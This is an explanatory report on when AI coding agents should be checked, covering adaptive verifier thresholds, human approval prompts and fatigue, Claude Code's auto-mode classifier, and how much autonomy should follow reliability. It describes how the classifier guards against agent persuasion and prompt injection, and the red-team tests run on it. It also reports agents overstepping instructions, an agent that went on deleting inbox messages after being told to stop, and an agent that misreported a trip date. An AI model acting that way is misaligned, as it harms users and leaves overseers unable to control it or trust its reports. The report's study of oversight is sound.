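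In practice, scores may not be calibrated and the kind of work may change, so the researchers' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, adjusts both thresholds as it runs. A designer sets one limit on the share of wrong answers the system accepts and another on the share of right answers it rejects. These limits guarantee a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate, in the terms used for single checks.

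Suppose the designer wants the system to accept at most 5 percent of wrong answers. When the expensive verifier finds a wrong answer that scored above the upper threshold, the algorithm raises that threshold. If the wrong answer scored lower, the algorithm reduces the threshold by one nineteenth as much. These changes balance out when 5 percent of wrong answers score above the threshold. The algorithm adjusts the lower threshold in a similar way to limit how many right answers the system rejects.

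The algorithm can learn only from answers that reach the expensive verifier. If the cheap score became overconfident and rated nearly every answer above 0.95, the system would accept nearly all of them and never detect its mistakes. The algorithm therefore also sends the expensive verifier a random sample of the high-scoring answers. If it audits one in ten, each audited answer moves the threshold ten times as far, to make up for the nine that were skipped.

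With these audits, the error limits hold for any sequence of questions and any cheap verifier, within a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the cheap verifier is inaccurate, more answers need the expensive check, but the limits still hold. With one audit in ten, a typical step size of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the worst-case margin is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. Measured error rates were better than this worst case and settled close to the researchers' target of 15 percent.

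Kiyani and colleagues measured the savings on small Sudoku puzzles, which a model filled in one digit at a time. One wrong digit usually makes a puzzle impossible to finish.

| Limit on each kind of error | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
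| Cheap checks only | 33.6% | 0 |

A limit of 1 percent removed 46 percent of the compute-heavy checks and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. It removed a smaller share of these checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the low-compute scores were less decisive. The system got 60 percent of those problems right with two compute-heavy checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8.

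The error limits apply to the average over all answers. If a coding agent makes hundreds of small edits and a few deletions, the system could meet a 5 percent limit overall while accepting most of the bad deletions. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger depends only on the score, not on what the answer is about. A designer could use separate thresholds for deletions, but they would adjust much more slowly because there are so few deletions to learn from.

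### Training the generator to decide

*LocalAgent* returns the decision of when to check to the generator and trains it to decide better. A small vision model judges whether two photographs show the same physical object, such as one particular pair of earphones. It can answer immediately or mark a suspicious area in each picture and send both areas to a verifier. The verifier compares their texture and shape with specialised image-matching software and returns a few numbers, which the model uses in its answer. The model makes a single decision rather than working through a long run, so an agent's history doesn't complicate the test of whether a model can learn when to check.

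To show the model when a check is worthwhile, the researchers ran the untrained model on each training example with and without the verifier's results. They marked an example as needing a check if the model was right only with those results, and as needing no check if it was right without them. Training therefore rewards a check mainly where it would have corrected a wrong answer. The researchers also marked some examples of both kinds as uncertain so that the model wouldn't learn too rigid a rule.

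During training, the model receives rewards for a correct answer, sensible use of the verifier, and the right format. If these were simply added together, the model could collect points for well-formed calls while getting the answer wrong. To prevent this, when the answer is wrong, the training lets the other two rewards together raise or lower the total only slightly.

After training, the model scored 80.7 percent on average over six sets of images, compared with 75.8 percent for a version trained on the same data without a verifier. It called the verifier on 12.13 percent of examples. Answers took 337 milliseconds on average, compared with 610 when the model always called the verifier and 258 when it answered directly. When trained without the labels for worthwhile checks, the model called the verifier on 31 percent of examples and scored about a point lower.

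The trained model aimed its checks at harder cases, but not very accurately. When comparing two photographs, it called the verifier on 11.3 percent of the pairs that the untrained model got wrong and 6.8 percent of those it got right. About a third of the pairs it checked were therefore ones the untrained model got wrong, compared with 23 percent of all pairs. This meets the basic condition for chosen checks to beat evenly spaced ones, but the trained model still left unchecked almost nine in ten of the pairs the untrained model got wrong.

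The checks also can't explain most of the improvement on these pairs. Accuracy rose by nearly 11 points, but the pairs that the untrained model got wrong and the trained model checked make up less than 3 percent of the total, so most of the gain must have come from better answers without the verifier. On the test images most similar to the training data, the model's score fell from 82.9 percent before training to 74.5 percent after.

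## When should a person do the checking?

An approval prompt is a scheduled check done by a person. In Claude Code's manual mode, most file edits, shell commands and network requests need the user's permission, according to Anthropic's documentation. The bug-fixing run could produce about 20 prompts, since 22 of its 40 steps edit code or run commands.

The harness can guarantee that every prompt appears, but not that anyone reads it. The break-even rule for a single check treats the detection rate as constant, which is reasonable for a set of tests. But a person who has just approved 49 harmless commands may barely glance at the fiftieth. If so, each prompt takes a few seconds to answer and also lowers the detection rate for later prompts.

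### How many dangerous commands do people stop?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

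The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

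Fatigue can explain only part of this result, since the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. The drop may exaggerate the effect of fatigue, because people who click through quickly see more prompts in a session. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through. Together, the two would have caught 89.6 percent.

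The comparison is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Somebody working on their employer's database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment can't show how either verifier would do on borderline cases, and it doesn't compare their false alarms.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

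Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude presented for approval.

### Why do people approve dangerous actions?

Many approval prompts give a person very little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. File edits and plans tend to come with more informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

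Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much additional information helps in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier copying.

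Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
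| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the eight-point difference between them could be due to chance. Showing more information had a clearer benefit. Between the first prompt and the last, the detection rate rose from 45 to 76 percent, while the time per decision doubled, an increase of 17 seconds. If an unsafe action would waste an hour, the longer check saves time overall when more than about 1.5 percent of actions are unsafe, ignoring the slight rise in false alarms. Routine commands are probably unsafe less often than that, so full explanations make more sense for a few consequential actions than for every command.

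More information can also give people false confidence. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when they read lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

People also don't always enforce the limits of their own requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6 percent of the time.

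For a second group, a model screened the actions first and passed ten of them to the person, including all seven that overreached. The participants blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach, and this group blocked the least overall.

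These people still did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and their only task was to supervise the assistant. More than a third of the actions were also overreach, which would make people more suspicious. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, though. About 90 percent of those asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted.

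Professional developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily more careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference was not significant.

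Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent said they approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't know of any. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. These self-reports don't show cause and effect, but they give little reason to expect that warning people about the risks would make them read prompts more closely. Developers who inspected file changes line by line were more careful with several kinds of action, including destructive commands.

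### How does automatic approval work?

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and it has since done so on all of them. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The harness first applies any rules the user has set to allow, block or ask about an action. It then allows most actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier before it runs. In the bug-fixing run, the agent could open files and edit the export function without review, but the classifier would check most of its later commands before they ran.

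Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the classifier, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the case before deciding. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It also increased misses from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to avoid needless blocks.

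The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. If it received those too, an agent might persuade it that a deletion was safe because the user had "implicitly" agreed. Anthropic also withholds tool results, so that malicious text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier directly.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked, but the agent continues with other work. Users can also require a prompt for particular commands, such as publishing code, and the harness enforces that rule regardless of the classifier's output.

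This change made checks by people less frequent and checks by a machine routine. The designer's rules determine which actions the classifier reviews, and repeated blocks trigger a check by a person. The agent can work for longer without waiting, but it has gained no control over when it is checked. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions, which discourages one of the checks that the agent does choose.

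### How far can users trust the classifier?

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live service's database. A model found such harm in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The result favours auto mode, but people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions.

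Outside tests had more mixed results. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. It missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far, which they attribute to a workload very different from ordinary use.

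In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts. But 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, and Willison wants more independent confirmation of the security results. One worry is a software package whose instructions include downloading files before running its tests. If the download tool is malicious, the command looks like an ordinary part of the work, and it is hard to see how a classifier would detect it.

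Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". This advice doesn't conflict with the tester study, which measured how people respond to a stream of prompts, not how they review one important change when they set aside time for it.

The classifier's errors also suggest that asking the user would help when it is unclear what they agreed to, since they can state what the classifier has to infer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's shared history.

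### From approving actions to interrupting them

Many people were already running sessions without approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

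Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions behind them. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

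This is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Not every interruption means that the user has found a mistake. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to continue alone.

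Monitoring also depends on attention. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch an agent closely for that long. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight participants said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. In three trials with a cooking game, participants saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original error, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

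Developers also use other kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the results afterwards. They also found generated code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which left the final check to a machine.

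Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and it warns against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, but the evidence on approval prompts largely supports it. The harder problem is making sure people are paying attention when their judgement is needed.

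### Do agents know when to ask?

An agent can also choose when a check happens by stopping to ask a person a question. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on minimal-complexity tasks. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

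Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent) and to get approval for an action (11 percent). Claude itself sorted these reasons into categories, so the shares are approximate.

The increase on complex tasks suggests that Claude can tell to some extent when it is uncertain. But the number of questions doesn't show whether they were the right ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests more directly whether agents ask the right questions, by giving them coding and database tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. It scores both the share of an agent's questions that were useful and the share of the real obstacles that it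 asked about, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything.

The leading models tested recovered at most a fraction of the performance they had with complete instructions. Some were confident but wrong, and did not detect that anything was missing. Others recognised their uncertainty but still made the error, or asked broad questions that didn't address the obstacle. However, after training on this score, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including tasks outside its training area.

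Another remedy is to separate finding questions from deciding which ones to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. Its method generates a broad set of possible questions, then filters for those whose answers would change how the code behaves. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands, another coding agent.

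Agents were similarly slow to consult a stronger model when they could choose whether to do so. A designer can give a stronger model more work whenever that is worthwhile, but a user who has to answer dozens of unnecessary questions may stop reading them. Failing to ask the user can also be more serious than failing to consult a stronger model, because testing cannot reveal which of two reasonable features the user wanted.

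### Which moments suit a person?

People check work slowly and pay less attention as the checks repeat, but users know best what they want. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey usually stepped in because the agent wasn't doing what they intended. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than they had asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command.

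A plan is a good place to catch such problems. It is short, it comes before the agent has done much work, and the user can compare it with what they had in mind. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes, but in most sessions it can't edit the code until the user approves. The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although it doesn't measure how often they catch problems. Some users may have rejected a sound plan because they changed their minds.

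*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a plan doesn't protect against errors of detail. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent planning a trip reported that it had selected July 4 when it had selected July 9. Tests and other automatic checks have to cover such details, or the person has to check again during a long task. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 39 of 48 participants preferred checks at intermediate points to a single check at the end.

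A person should also check when the goal is ambiguous, and 57 percent of the surveyed developers wanted agents to check in when instructions were unclear. Because agents often miss the questions they should ask, a designer could require them to list their assumptions in the plan. The user is already reading the plan, so this adds little interruption, and the agent doesn't have to recognise which assumption is doubtful. The list can't help with ambiguity that only appears once the work is under way, so agents still need to be able to stop and ask.

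Irreversible actions justify a prompt because the loss is so large. Of the developers surveyed, 65 percent wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of tool calls made through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would see a prompt about once in every 125 actions, which leaves time for a full explanation of each irreversible action. The estimate comes from a model's reading of individual calls, and the rate will be higher in some kinds of work.

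Some products already use several levels of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it refuses some high-risk tasks.

The harness has to enforce these prompts. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Even an enforced prompt should not replace the classifier, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that they could see. If the classifier reviews the action first, the prompt can also show the person what the classifier found.

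## Should autonomy rise with reliability?

Developers often remove checks when a better model comes out. They add a check because the model makes a certain kind of mistake. A better model makes that mistake less often, so the check catches fewer errors but takes just as long. Eventually the check isn't worth the time it takes, and developers should remove it and let the agent work longer on its own.

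The break-even rule for a single check supports this argument if nothing else changes. In the earlier example, the break-even error rate was about 8 percent for a missed bug that wastes 100 minutes and 0.8 percent for one that wastes 1,000. If a new model cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 5, the designer should drop the check for the 100-minute bug and keep it for the 1,000-minute bug. So a more reliable model justifies more autonomy on some tasks than on others.

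Controls built for an older model can also limit a newer one. gu-log's *How the Claude Code Team Designs Tools* (2026) retells an account by Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic. Early versions of the product kept losing track of their tasks, so the team added a to-do list and had the harness remind the model of it every five turns. With later models, the reminders made Claude stick to the list even when the plan needed to change.

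The team has since relaxed some instructions about checking too, as Shihipar and a colleague, Cat Wu, explained in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The team used to instruct the model, in Claude Code's prompt, always to verify changes to a user interface. It now instructs the model to run the app after larger changes, and the model judges what counts as large. Only the strongest models get the shorter prompt, and older ones keep the full instructions.

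### One app builder, two models

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, Anthropic, March 2026) gives the most detailed evidence for the argument. Its harness had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested the running app by clicking through it as a user would.

Rajasekaran used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The planner specified 16 features, and the generator built them in ten stages, called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on a contract that defined what the finished work had to do. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator then tested the app and graded it on measures such as functionality and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint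 failed and the generator received a list of faults.

A single agent with the same model and request produced an app that looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the player. The full harness produced a playable game, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. It also cost over 20 times as much. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about the same experiments, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say the full run took about six hours and cost about $200.

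This comparison can't show how much the checks contributed, because the harness also had a planner and a far larger budget. A fairer test would give the single agent the planner's specification and the same budget as the harness, to spend on repeated attempts.

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness by cutting many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 around then, and with the new model Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the app only after the generator had finished building it. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator built apps with fewer features.

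The test for the simpler harness was to build a music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that several core features were only for show. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, for example, and the instruments had no control panels. In a second round, it found that the record button didn't record and that users couldn't split clips.

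Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone, and is unnecessary overhead on easier tasks. A better model can do more tasks without an evaluator, but it still needs one for tasks near or beyond the limit of what it can do reliably.

This fits the break-even rule, but the evidence is weak. One developer judged a handful of runs, using an evaluator tuned to match their own judgement. The model, the task and the harness all changed between the two main runs, so the lower cost could have come from any of them. Dropping the sprints also changed how the generator divided its work and how often the evaluator checked it.

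Even within Anthropic, accounts differ on which model made another part of the harness unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared its context limit, so developers had the harness clear the context and restart. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early, while Prabaker said in the talk that the behaviour disappeared with Opus 4.6. Developers seem to make many decisions about when to remove parts of the harness informally.

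The experiment says little about agent-chosen checking, because Rajasekaran still decided when the evaluator ran.

### Do stronger models need less structure?

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports a better-controlled test on machine learning competitions. It compared four elaborate harnesses with a single agent session that had only a few basic tools, using the same models, hardware and time for each. None of the elaborate harnesses beat the single session with any of the strongest models. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of them scored higher on average, but the difference was uncertain.

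Adding more agents didn't help either. In 14 competitions, the single session won a medal 55.7 percent of the time, while three agents that worked in parallel and could message one another won one 33.3 percent of the time. The three agents produced a medal-winning entry in 53 percent of cases, but often submitted a different one.

These results support leaving more decisions to a strong agent, but such an agent may still need good feedback. Most of the unnecessary structure was for organising the search for a solution, not for checking it. The agent could run its code and calculate its own validation scores at any time, though it never saw its scores on the hidden test. Letting the model work with files and run code directly made a bigger difference than anything else in the study.

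Strong models also differ in how much help they need. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 60 percent with a lean harness called PI and 49 percent with OpenHands. Claude Opus 5 solved 30 percent with PI and 57 percent with OpenHands.

Small details of a harness can have large effects. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so an agent can wait indefinitely for one that never finishes, but GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on most commands. Li and colleagues also found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent took its own check as proof that the task was done. Reliability therefore depends on the harness and the kind of task as well as the model, so a developer can't infer it from the model's name alone.

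Even strong models may need structure on longer tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) argues that on short tasks a harness mostly compensates for weaker models' gaps, while on long coding tasks its planning, record-keeping and verification help strong models finish work they couldn't complete alone. If people give better models harder work, the error rate may not fall, and the old checks may still be worth running.

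### Is autonomy a separate design choice?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, object to treating autonomy as an inevitable result of capability. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is blocked or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can only watch the agent or, in an emergency, switch it off.

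One example uses the same model, tools and request at all five levels of autonomy. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the lowest level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the highest, the agent delivers a finished report. A capable agent can therefore have very little autonomy, and a weaker one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined.

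Some reasons for limiting autonomy have nothing to do with errors. Someone who wants to learn data analysis gains little from an agent that does it perfectly. In legal or other high-stakes work, a person may have to stay involved so that somebody is accountable for the decisions.

This objection is right that reliability can't settle how much autonomy an agent should have, but reliability still limits how much is sensible. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly holds that an assessment of what an agent can do informs, but doesn't determine, how much autonomy an organisation allows it.

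Feng and colleagues also propose a way to find the limit, called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. This shows the least user involvement the agent needs to reach the threshold, though a designer can always choose more.

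### Does the task matter more than the model?

In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) argues that the right level of autonomy depends entirely on the task, specifically on whether the work is easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo. Yoon compares trusting an agent because its model has improved to skipping a seatbelt because the car is nicer.

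| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | The agent works by itself, so far mostly on small tasks | The agent does the work, but it must pass a final safety check, as when PostHog rewrote the program that reads its database queries |
| Hard to check | A person judges each draft, as when the aim is to make code more readable | A person does the work with the agent's help, as when PostHog changed a hidden assumption behind all its customers' feature settings |

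The query program shows how much autonomy a good check can allow. The engineer barely read the agent's code, because a machine could test whether it gave the right results. Every query at PostHog depends on the program, so the company first ran the new version in the background, then switched to it in stages.

Yoon's two questions correspond closely to terms in the break-even rule. Work that is easy to check has a high detection rate, and a mistake that is easy to undo causes a small loss. The rule also includes the chance of an error, which does depend on the model. Even on an easily checked task, an agent that fails half the time will spend much of its run on repairs.

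The model can also affect how easy the work is to check. Yoon expects models to take over more of the checks that now need human judgement. That may happen, but models were hardly better than chance at judging the difficult finished code in Cuadron and Gupta's study, so having a verifier doesn't by itself make a task easy to check.

Yoon is most persuasive on how a designer can increase autonomy without waiting for a better model. The designer can split a task so that the agent gets only the safe parts, run commands in a trial mode by default, limit the agent's access, or put new code behind a switch that turns it off instantly. Each of these limits the harm a mistake can do, so an agent that is no more reliable than before can safely do more on its own.

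### Average success and reliability

The argument for removing checks also fails if developers judge reliability by average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the assistant tasks.

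One of their measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that has a 60 percent chance of solving each task has the same accuracy but scores only 0.04 over many attempts. A designer can find out which tasks the first agent fails and check only those, but has to check everything the second agent does.

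Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They used two benchmarks with one harness each, so other kinds of work could show a different trend.

They also had the agent rate its confidence in its work after each task. Recent models were better calibrated than older ones. To choose its checks well, though, an agent also has to be less confident when it has failed than when it has succeeded. Recent models were generally better at this in customer service, but not noticeably better on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest did worse than older ones.

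A model can therefore make fewer errors without getting better at identifying them. Fewer errors justify scheduling checks further apart. But before letting the agent choose when to be checked, a designer needs separate evidence that its uncertainty is higher on the work that is more likely to be wrong.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. The most capable recent models broke rules less often, and most violations were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues still leave safety out of their overall score, because an agent could behave well 99 percent of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. They recommend requiring more reliability as autonomy rises. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but it is a poor choice for unattended work.

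### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic claims that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Its strongest evidence comes from its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

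Success improved as interventions became less frequent, so people probably no longer needed some of the earlier ones. But the remaining 3.3 may be the ones that prevent failures, and the figures can't show how many of them are unnecessary. Many interventions also supply information that only the user has, which a more reliable model would still lack.

The doubling is hard to interpret too. Claude itself judged which tasks were difficult and whether it had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't give the success rates, and a rise from 20 to 40 percent would justify much less autonomy than a rise from 45 to 90. The product and its users may also have improved.

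Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. Some of the apparent gap may also be sensible caution, since few users would leave an agent unchecked on work that it fails half the time.

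Researchers could measure the gap properly by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents with more or less supervision, then comparing the quality of the finished work and how much time people spent on it.

People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical on long tasks, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, may give agents more of the complex work. Claude estimated these shares and tended to overstate human involvement. Even so, agents may have too little autonomy on easy work and too much on hard work.

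### How can a designer remove checks safely?

A designer who wants to base an agent's autonomy on its reliability has to measure reliability separately for each type of task. "Coding" is too broad a category, because fixing a display error and changing stored customer data differ in how often the agent fails, how easily a test catches the failure, and how much harm the failure does. The agent should attempt some tasks several times, and something other than the agent should grade the results.

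A short run of good results is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent gets a share p of its tasks wrong, the chance that n results in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. With the verifier from the earlier examples, the designer would need the following evidence to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that a check is no longer worthwhile.

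| Loss from a missed error | Error rate at which the check breaks even | Correct results needed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 8% | About 35 |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.8% | About 360 |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.08% | About 3,600 |

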